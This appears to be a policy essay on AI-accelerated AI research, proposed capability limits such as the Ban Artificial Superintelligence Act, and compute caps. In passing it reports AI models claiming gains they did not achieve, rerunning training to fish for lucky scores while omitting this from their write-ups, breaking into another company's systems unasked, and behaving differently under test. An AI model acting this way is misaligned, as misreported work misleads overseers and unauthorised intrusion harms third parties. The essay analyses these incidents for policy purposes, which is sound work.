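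The early part of the loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, seems to be running already. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that the company's AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as before, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. The estimate has a wide range, from about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how strong the case is.

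In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on that assessment, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute, and AI's help with research speeds up only the methods. To double the overall pace, methods must improve three times as fast if they supplied half of earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

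Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of improvement in methods = √(research labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute growing no faster than before, doubling the pace requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour each year. Cotra guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI has multiplied research labour by about ten, close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff informally report.

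This is more like each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, which is Bostrom's speed form. Cotra stresses that it is nothing like hiring ten times as many people. Combining the formula with Toby Ord's estimate of how much large teams of agents waste on coordination shows that adding researchers raises the pace much less than speeding them up. A hundred times as many AI researchers would do only 10 to 25 times as much work, and so raise the pace only three- to fivefold. If a limit also allows them to run at 100 times human speed, the formula gives another factor of ten. These calculations stretch both estimates well past the data behind them. They also leave out the time that experiments take to run, which faster thinking doesn't remove.

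### Two attempts to automate AI research

Doubling the pace of a company's human researchers is still far from replacing them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested directly for Epoch AI whether AI could replace researchers. They asked two models to invent a new post-training technique, a way to improve a model after its main training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on it, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

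On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its technique slowed training, and with equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance, although the model claimed it did. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance. Fable described some reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up barely mentioned its reruns, and Sol's didn't mention any.

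Newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, also fell short. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the known method without attribution. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. AI therefore had trouble both coming up with a good idea and carrying one out.

Agents did no better on questions that had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to run the model and a separate budget for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both,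 giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had proposed sensible directions, close to those the human authors had taken, but dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small or artificial datasets. Both stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They had AI reviewers criticise their drafts, and no review recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviewers identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing work. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the failures recurred.

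The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a tiny sample. Still, the scores are low enough that bias probably doesn't explain them.

### What the experiments imply about larger workforces

Neither experiment tried thousands of agents. In Owen and Bye's test, more agents might help a little, because a score can pick out the best of many attempts. But they would also produce more false successes. If a useless method's score varies at random, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 standard deviations, and the best of a thousand by more than three. A careful operator would rerun the winner several times to see whether the gain was real, which takes little compute compared with the thousand runs.

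Using more agents looks less promising for the work that Kirgis and colleagues set. The agents already had critics who could tell that the papers were bad, but they needed someone who knew what to do about it. Since a different model failed in the same ways, more copies would probably share the weakness and might well just produce more rejected papers.

METR had models design new tests of AI ability (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Its staff found none of the designs useful, although models were still improving exponentially at some kinds of work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong reported that none of six recent models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,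 November 2026).

None of this contradicts METR's finding at Anthropic, where people choose the questions and judge the answers while AI does much of the work in between. A company can double its pace this way even if it wouldn't trust any of its AI workers to run a project alone.

The results are a poor guide to newer models. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast and say that current models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The results are an even poorer guide to AI workers at the proposed limit. An AI that can't tell a promising research direction from a dead end isn't expert-level across fields. AI at the limit will by definition have overcome these failures, and the feedback problem will then be at its worst.

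This is a reason to set the limit lower, just short of good research judgement. AI workers could then do much useful engineering, medicine and administration, while people would still limit the pace of AI research. The lower limit would give up some of the benefits Alexander describes, above all the billion alignment researchers. A government could instead keep the higher limit and forbid its AI workers to do research that raises capability, but it would then have to distinguish that research from safety research.

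### The case that no limit is needed

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the study of the rejected papers, expect AI to change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI research has many parts and the slowest will limit its overall speed. If AI speeds up half of the work a hundredfold and leaves the rest alone, research overall goes only about twice as fast. If it speeds up 90% of the work that much, research goes about nine times as fast. The slow part could be compute, real-world data or an obstacle nobody has noticed yet. They acknowledge that they are known for this view, and say they recruited collaborators who don't all share it.

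On this view, a limit is both unnecessary and harmful. The two men argue, in a passage a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten, that stopping the spread of AI concentrates the market in fewer hands. They worry mainly about people misusing AI, for instance to undermine democracy or widen inequality, and the best defence against that may be wider access to powerful AI.

One reader who doubted that AI would take off suddenly didn't mind a ceiling, because they thought AI would never grow fast enough to reach it. If that is right, the ceiling itself would hold nothing back. The main drawbacks would be the inspectors, chip registers and official powers needed to enforce it, which would exist anyway and which somebody could abuse.

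Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, goes further in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, arguing that intelligence isn't a single quantity on which machines could overtake people, that self-improvement always levels off, and that computers have no goals except those people give them. To illustrate the second claim, Kaplan imagines a web browser whose loading time falls from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth, but which can never load a page before the user asks for it. That browser still becomes a hundred times faster before it levels off. Self-improving AI may level off too, but a government needs to know whether it would do so while people could still control it.

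Kaplan's claim about goals is stronger, but it doesn't settle much. An AI with no goals of its own can still do great damage during an ordinary task, and a more capable one can do more. In Kaplan's account of the attack on Hugging Face, the AI finished its assigned task and reported back, after OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told it to look for complex ways to break in. That account may be right, but the AI still broke into another company's systems without being asked to.

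### The case that a limit comes too late

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from METR's findings that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. Cotra's simplest extrapolation also puts superintelligence within a year. Even Kokotajlo, whose plan needs time, has a median estimate of the end of 2028 for when AI research will be fully automated. Alexander reports that the equipment for checking what runs in a rival's data centres would take one or two years to prepare. If the shortest of these forecasts is right, expert-level AI will arrive before anyone can enforce a limit on it, and only an immediate halt would help.

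Extrapolating from one year at one company is risky, and Cotra calls the result naive. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles. Governments would have considerably longer if the speed-up were 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range. But forecasters have recently underestimated the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

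People who find the limit too weak can also point to Kokotajlo's 15%, since no regulator would license an aircraft with a 15% chance of crashing. Kokotajlo agrees that the plan is Russian roulette with everyone's lives, and defends it only because the alternatives look worse.

### The price of waiting

About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that better medicine might cure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore argues that creating superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette.

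Bostrom's simplest calculation counts only people alive today. It assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because superintelligence would end ageing. Creating it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom doesn't conclude that such a risk would be acceptable. In his more complicated models, the best course under many assumptions is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

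That is closer to a limit at expert level than the surgery comparison suggests, but a brief pause differs from one lasting ten years. At present death rates, about 7% of people now alive would die during a ten-year pause. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% without the pause, the pause improves the chance that people alive today live to benefit only if it cuts that risk below 14%. If expert-level AI workers found cures that halved the death rate, cutting the risk below 17% would be enough.

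| Risk without a pause | Risk after ten years must fall below | If cures halve the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 48% |
| 20% | 14% | 17% |
| 2% | No reduction is enough | No reduction is enough |

Much of the disagreement over delay is therefore about the starting risk. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues, and a fall from 50% to 15% would be several times larger than needed to justify the pause. Someone who puts the risk at 2% should oppose the pause on these terms, even if it removed the risk entirely. As Bostrom points out, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't examine the case for minimising the risk of extinction for the sake of future generations, which would favour waiting much longer.

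Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers. Kaplan mentions engineered viruses, asteroids and runaway climate change, and objects that a ban might block tools that could protect us, such as a universal vaccine. A limit at expert level would block only the protections that take more than expert ability to invent. One reader of Astral Codex Ten similarly objected that halting AI development ten years ago would have deprived biology of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Another replied that AlphaFold does one narrow job, and that worrying about superintelligence is no reason to stop such systems.

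A less optimistic reply is that society may need superintelligence for problems that experts can't solve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the suggestion that people should work only on alignment now and leave every other problem to an aligned superintelligence. If that is right, each year of delay postpones the best way of solving those problems. The suggestion is much less persuasive for problems that expert-level AI would itself cause, such as cheap bioweapons, because they would arise before superintelligence was available to solve them.

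*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) offers a way to weigh the risk of developing AI further against the risk of waiting. Another month of waiting is worthwhile if that month's research removes more risk from later development than the wait adds. Suppose, using invented figures, that the remaining development risk is 20%, each month of research cuts a fiftieth of what remains, and each month of waiting carries a 0.1% risk of some other disaster, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. The first month removes 0.4 percentage points of risk and adds 0.1, so waiting is worthwhile. But as the development risk shrinks, each month of research removes less of it, while the monthly risk of another disaster stays the same. With these figures, the pause should end after a little under six years.

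Alexander guesses that the same crossing point is decades away, but not centuries. If AI workers made research five times as productive, cutting the remaining risk by a tenth each month, the point would come after about two and a half years. If they also made pandemics more likely, it would come even sooner.

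## Limits defined by what an AI system can do

Before a government can stop AI at a given level, someone has to write a test for which models developers may build. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to write one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced in the US Congress on 23 September. A British bill has the same aim, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

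OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Astra is therefore a useful test case for the Act.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

The Act would ban any system that meets either of two definitions, one about performance and one about danger. The performance definition seems to have changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar written before the bill was introduced, described AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Accounts of the introduced bill leave out "match". Stan (2026), in *Sanders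 superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes "exceeds".

Either wording sets the limit far below superintelligence as usually defined, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. The early wording would outlaw AI that merely equalled people across many fields, and under it Brockman's remark about Astra would come close to admitting a violation.

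Whether the later wording covers Astra depends on which humans a court compares it with. Astra would probably beat an ordinary adult at most written exams in law, chemistry or programming, but it would do much worse against the best specialist in each field. Epoch AI tried six recent models, including a later version of Astra, on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees.

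The result also depends on how the drafter counts domains. Suppose Astra beats people at mathematics and programming but loses in law, medicine, teaching and negotiation, so it wins in two domains out of six. If the drafter splits mathematics and programming into four branches each, Astra wins in eight out of twelve, which is "most", although its abilities haven't changed.

The expert-level workforce that *AI 2040* would permit is more likely than Astra to be banned. The early wording would plainly forbid it. The later wording would allow it only if courts compared it with the best specialists and it matched or fell short of them in at least half the domains.

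The danger definition covers AI that could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. The early summary added "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example. The AI's intentions don't matter, so a perfectly obedient AI would be illegal if it had this ability. Astra probably doesn't have it, though nobody can run an experiment to confirm that.

It is harder to decide whether "system" means one copy or all the copies working together. The takeover of the internet that Amodei fears would require many copies working together. If those copies count as one system, an operator could make a legal model illegal just by renting more chips to run more copies. The Act would then limit the number of copies as well as their capability, without specifying a maximum.

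### The precursor traits

The Act also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The Act lists six such traits, according to Del Schlangen, who criticised the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. Any one of them makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy.

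The ban applies to deployment inside a company as well as to public release. Developers often use their strongest models privately first, as OpenAI did with the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so a law that covered only products on sale would miss those models.

The traits include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and to get around restrictions in order to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Each can mean something alarming or something quite ordinary:

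| Trait | A narrow reading | A broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Completes whole research projects without people | Writes code for AI researchers |
| Hacking into computers | Breaks into well-defended networks unaided | Exploits a known flaw in an old program |
| Helping to design weapons | Supplies a step that experts couldn't find elsewhere | Explains university chemistry |
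| Deceiving humans | Hides its aims from its operator | Bluffs at poker |
| Modifying its own functions | Retrains its own weights | Edits a file that holds its instructions |

Astra has all five traits under the broad readings, but so do many weaker models. Under the narrow readings, Astra probably lacks at least the first trait, judging by its results in Epoch AI's experiment.

Even on a narrow reading, however, the research trait rules out expert-level AI, because such AI could automate AI research. The Act would therefore prevent AI workers held at a capability limit from discovering how to exceed it. It would also forbid the billion AI alignment researchers on whom Kokotajlo's plan relies, because the same ability is used to research alignment and to make AI more capable.

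Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement and pointed to the Act when asked how the ban would work. The Act uses that term once and doesn't define it.

### The pause, the permits and the penalties

The Act's pause on advanced AI instead applies to systems whose training took 10²⁵ or more operations, Stan reports. Aguirre estimates that the leading models of early 2025 had already reached that level, so the pause would almost certainly cover any successor to Astra. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the Act might be slow to fill the department's posts, but that would prolong the pause.

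After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing the model to the public. The department, advised by an expert board, would watch for dangerous abilities at every stage of a model's life and supervise their removal. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

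Individuals who break the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government forces them to dissolve. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders compares the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness roughly means knowingly taking a serious risk. This is a problem for AI developers, who learn what a model can do mainly by testing it after training. Suppose a company's last model failed every hacking test but came close on several, and the larger model it trains next passes. By the time the company sees the results, it has already developed a banned system, and a prosecutor could argue that it knew this might happen.

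The loose wording could endanger the Act as well as the companies, because American courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits. One could argue that the law should make companies this cautious, since nobody would excuse a company for building a bomb because it wasn't sure the bomb would work. That comparison is imperfect, because a bomb maker knows what the law forbids.

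### Whether the Act bans AI already in use

Schlangen's main objection is that the Act would outlaw the AI that leading developers build today because of what it could do, rather than any harm it has done. The evidence comes from the sponsors' press release, in which they wrote that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are traits the Act lists. Schlangen concedes that people could argue over whether the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

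The part of this objection about research is weaker than it looks, because a court could read "automate" as doing the whole process without people, and the AI-written papers that human reviewers rejected suggest that current models can't do that. The part about hacking is much harder to answer. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in the Hugging Face incident, and a developer that faces prison is unlikely to rely on a court to interpret the law leniently.

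The sponsors don't seem to regard this reach as a mistake. They cited the abilities of current models as a reason for the bill, and Sanders said it was irresponsible to let companies make their products "even more advanced" if the companies admit they are losing control. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Both remarks fit the pause better than the precursor ban. A pause leaves existing models alone, while a ban on possessing and deploying any system with one of the traits could force companies to withdraw models people use every day.

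The department can supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to keep a model once the offending ability was gone. But removing an ability cleanly is difficult. An AI worker that finds security flaws to fix them needs much the same skill as one that finds them to break in. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the Act bans the ability itself, and a model that refuses may still have it.

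Better drafting could address much of the objection. Congress could exempt models released before a certain date and set a threshold for each trait, such as breaking into a defended network without human help. It would then have to decide how much of each ability is too much, a decision it can avoid by using the phrase "could lead to".

### Restricting a combination of properties

Aguirre replaces the vague term "human-level" with a definition of AGI as the combination of high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (broad scope and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He argues that the danger comes from combining these properties, which would also let AI replace people entirely.

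Developers of systems that combine all three would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm their AI caused even if they had taken every reasonable care. Safe harbours, or legal protections from that liability, would encourage companies to build more limited systems. The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed them. Aguirre also proposes caps on compute.

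The accounting office could do quite well under these rules. An AI auditor that works alone at expert level but knows only auditing has high autonomy and intelligence but little generality. The table applies Aguirre's test and the Act's performance definition to this auditor and to some other systems, most of them invented:

| System | Property it lacks | Aguirre's strict liability | The Act's performance definition |
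|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | Autonomy and generality | No | Not covered |
| Expert auditor that works alone | Generality | No | Not covered |
| Expert adviser in every field, with a person approving each step | Autonomy | No | Probably covered |
| Office assistant that works alone at a trainee's level | Intelligence | No | Probably not covered |
| Expert-level AI worker in every field | None | Yes | Probably covered |

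The two approaches differ most in how they treat an AI that answers questions but doesn't act on its own. The Act's performance definition ignores autonomy, so it treats such an AI like one that does act on its own. The precursor traits could also cover some narrow systems that Aguirre would encourage, such as a biology model that designs medicines but might also be able to help design a biological weapon.

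Astra is close to Aguirre's threshold. It is general and can work alone for long periods, but it falls short of top human ability in many fields. Whether its developer would face strict liability depends on how far short a system must fall to count as safe. Aguirre's definition has the same difficulty with generality and autonomy.

Autonomy is especially hard to determine because it depends partly on how an operator runs the model. Someone could take the adviser that needs approval for each step and write a short program that approves everything. Chatbots became AI workers in a similar way, when developers gave them tools and let them continue without waiting for a person. A regulator would therefore have to inspect both the model and how companies use it.

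Limits on generality have a similar gap. A company could run a thousand AIs expert in auditing, a thousand in law and a thousand in programming, plus another that sends each job to the right one. To a customer, this would look a lot like a general expert. Aguirre accepts combinations of tools as long as people oversee the whole system. That works when there are few actions to approve, but a person who has to approve thousands a day will soon do so without looking, which makes the system autonomous in practice.

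Still, this compromise is more generous than the Act. It would permit an enormous workforce of AI specialists, and much of the work that suits large numbers of AI workers, such as translation or invoice processing, doesn't need a worker who can do everything. The loss would be greatest in work that crosses fields, where people would have to connect the specialists' results.

Strict liability also has a limit as a deterrent, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. A hypothetical company worth $500 billion whose AI did $5 trillion of damage could compensate victims for at most a tenth of their losses. In the worst case, where people lose control of AI altogether, no court would be left to hear the claim. Liability suits large but ordinary accidents better than the disasters that worry Aguirre most, which is presumably why he also wants guarantees and compute caps.

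### Why ability is hard to measure

To enforce any legal limit on capability, someone has to determine whether a model exceeds it. No single number describes a model's ability well, because AI is much better at some tasks than others. A limit on average ability would allow a model that is mediocre at most things but superhuman at designing viruses, while a limit on a model's single best skill would have banned chess programs decades ago.

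A good test also becomes less useful once the best models get nearly every question right, because their scores are then too close to tell the models apart. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and one model answers 97% of such questions correctly while another answers 98.5%. The expected gap is three questions, which luck could easily produce or hide. Yet if the models got each step of the accounting office's 100-step audit right at those rates, the first would complete the audit about 5% of the time and the second about 22%.

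Harder tests help for a while, but a limit near superintelligence would need questions that no human can answer. Examiners could still grade mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, but not 20-year economic plans.

A model may also become more capable after the regulator has tested it. Its owner can connect it to better tools, let it think for longer or run it many times and keep the best result. A regulator who tests the model once on a hard task may well record a failure, even if an operator who kept trying would soon succeed. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model. The sponsors' early summary tried to cover such gains by including systems that someone could easily modify. But modifications range from an afternoon's work to a $10 million training run, and the summary doesn't specify which of them count as easy.

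A regulator could test each model with the best available tools and far more compute than most users would buy, then set the legal limit some way below the point where models become dangerous. This would make the limit safer but would also ban some harmless models. The size of the margin would still be a guess, because nobody knows what tools people will invent next year.

Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a poor score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

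### What a regulator could test today

Specific dangerous skills are easier to measure than general intelligence. For hacking, testers can build isolated copies of company networks and count how many the model breaks into. Success is usually obvious, but testers learn less from failure. If a model fails on all 50 test networks, its true success rate on similar networks could be as high as about 6%. At that rate, an operator who sent 1,000 copies against 1,000 such networks would break into about 60 of them. A level of skill that is safe in one copy may therefore be unsafe in a large workforce, so a hacking limit would have to account for the number of copies running.

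Testing whether a model helps people with weapons requires human participants. Testers could give one group of students the model and another only the internet, then set both groups a harmless task that takes similar skills. To reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, they would need about 200 students in each group. A government could afford this, but the process would be slow if developers release new models every few weeks. The results would also apply only to students. A model might help a trained biologist a great deal but be useless to students, or the reverse.

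Some of this work has to be secret, because a published test of weapons knowledge would help someone building a weapon. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, would require the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, to start a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. According to Congress Docket, the programme's duties would include running standardised and classified tests and trying to break models' safeguards using the methods of skilled attackers. Independent assessors would take part where feasible. The programme would also develop evidence-based standards and propose options for regulation, so Congress could see test results before setting a limit.

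Regulators can only test indirectly whether a model meets the Act's definition of danger. They can check whether it can copy itself to another computer, resist a shutdown command or persuade people to give it money. Doing all three wouldn't show that a model could disempower humanity, and a model that failed at one might still find another way to do it.

The ability to speed up AI research is the precursor trait that matters most for a capability limit, and it is also among the hardest to measure. If a law defined "greatly accelerate" as doubling the pace of research, METR's estimate for Anthropic would be at the threshold, with plausible values on both sides. The regulator would also need the internal data that Anthropic redacted from METR's published report.

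A direct test might work better. A regulator could, as Epoch AI has done, ask a model to improve on existing training methods and compare the gain with that of a recent human invention. A law could set the limit at, say, half the human gain. But new models learn about published inventions from their training data, so the regulator would need a steady supply of good unpublished inventions, and researchers willing to keep them secret until it had tested the next model.

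## Limits on computing power and on research

A government can avoid many of these testing problems by limiting what goes into an AI model instead of what the model can do. Developers make AI more capable mainly by using more compute and finding better methods, and a regulator can restrict both before a dangerous model exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that does this. They would have preferred to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

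Compute is also easier to control than software. Aguirre points out that software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, while AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. A numerical limit on compute leaves less room for argument than a limit on capability. Lawyers could spend years disputing whether GPT-6 Astra beats humans in most domains, but there is a definite answer to whether a training run used more than 10²⁴ operations. The United States and the Soviet Union also chose a numerical limit in 1974, when they agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

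But compute is only a rough guide to capability. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in capability if one developer has better methods, and methods keep improving.

### A treaty that stops training at 10²⁴ operations

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) regard even a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction as unacceptable. Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to build superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Any unauthorised training above the treaty's limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the resulting model can do, so nobody would have to test for that ability.

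The rules depend on the size of the training run:

- Below 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100 chips can reach in about a week, developers need no permission.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, they must report the run beforehand, show inspectors the code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both agree in writing before training starts.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the same 16 chips two years, training is illegal, though the coalition could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medicine.

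Anyone with more than 16 such chips would have to keep them where inspectors can monitor them. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many are public. Governments can't stop people from using the public models, but they could use the limit on further training to stop anyone from improving them much.

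The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and have been growing about fivefold a year. Developers seldom publish figures for their newest models. Another year of growth at that rate would put the largest runs of late 2026 at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the treaty's limit.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to |
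|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring starts under the treaty |
| 10²³ | The treaty's limit on further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ | The treaty's limit on new models |
| 3 to 5 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B |
| 10²⁵ | The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| Above 10²⁶ | The largest runs in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre's proposed cap |

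Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because they expect that better methods will make a model of that size much more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. They note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, so navies had to scrap dozens of large warships.

The treaty would stop AI workers from getting much better without directly limiting how many of them companies run. Companies could keep using existing models on monitored chips and add copies as they got more chips. New general-purpose models would at first be weaker than existing ones, so an office might use the same AI auditor for decades.

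This depends on existing models being unable to do much AI research. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously have that ability, and designed the treaty mainly to control training. They warned that once AI can automate much of AI development, governments will also have to control how people run AI. METR found that AI has probably helped to double Anthropic's pace, which suggests that AI has reached this point or soon will. A treaty signed today would therefore have to cover what AI workers do as well as how developers train them.

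### Aguirre's caps on training and on speed

Aguirre proposes a much higher cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any developer had used when he published it in March 2025. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will probably pass the cap in the first half of 2027. Aguirre intends the cap to prevent runaway superintelligence, and accepts that it probably wouldn't prevent AI about as capable as the best humans. He relies on liability and licensing to do that.

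A low cap would still allow a lot of useful narrow AI. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took about 1/100,000 as much compute as GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. A system that small wouldn't need monitoring under the treaty.

Aguirre's unusually strict count includes all the computation that contributed to an answer, such as preparing the training data and training any larger model that produced some of that data. A developer therefore couldn't use a huge model to teach a small one and report only the small one's training. The computation a model uses while reasoning counts too, which closes much of the loophole that reasoning models create in a cap on training alone. If training used 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the model could spend only 10²⁶ on any one line of work before a person made a significant contribution to it.

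A second cap limits an AI system to 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about the raw computing power of 100,000 H100 chips or, by Carl Shulman's rough comparison, 100,000 human brains. Unlike a cap on training, it restricts the speed and size of a connected group of AI workers. It doesn't restrict the total number of workers, because a company could run many separate groups.

The limit is high. If each of the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes swarm had its own H100, which is a guess, the swarm would have run at a tenth of the speed limit, and its 88 hours of work would have used about 0.3% of the total allowance. The run would have been legal, though training the underlying model might not have been.

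To enforce the caps, Aguirre proposes chips that stop after a certain amount of computation unless a regulator renews their permission. An international agency could later raise the caps if safety improved, or lower them to offset better methods.

### How better methods erode a cap

If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, then after t years a training run at a fixed cap achieves what once took gᵗ times as much compute. At g = 3, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the gain is tenfold after about 2.1 years and a hundredfold after about 4.2. A developer complying with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2029 could then train a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025.

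Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals almost two years of progress at g = 3. Regulators might get little warning of the next such jump.

The chips needed for a given computation also get about 1.3 times cheaper each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Combined with g = 3, this cuts the cost of reaching a given capability by a factor of 3.9 each year. A training run that costs $60 million today would cost about $1 million in three years, and many more people could afford it.

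Estimates of g vary a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* estimates about 3 after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, but this is for running models, not training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more.

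Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one scale of capability, on which a model's score C depends on its training compute F:

C = k · log F + b

Here k describes how much extra compute helps, and b describes how good the methods are. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models in the same generation used the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The plausible range for this factor is 1 to 50, mainly because the three generations gave quite different values of k.

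These results also suggest that a cap freezing training compute would slow AI progress by a little less than half. The best models gained 0.55 points a year on this scale, and better methods alone would have given them about 0.3, though that second estimate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

### Whether progress in methods needs growing compute

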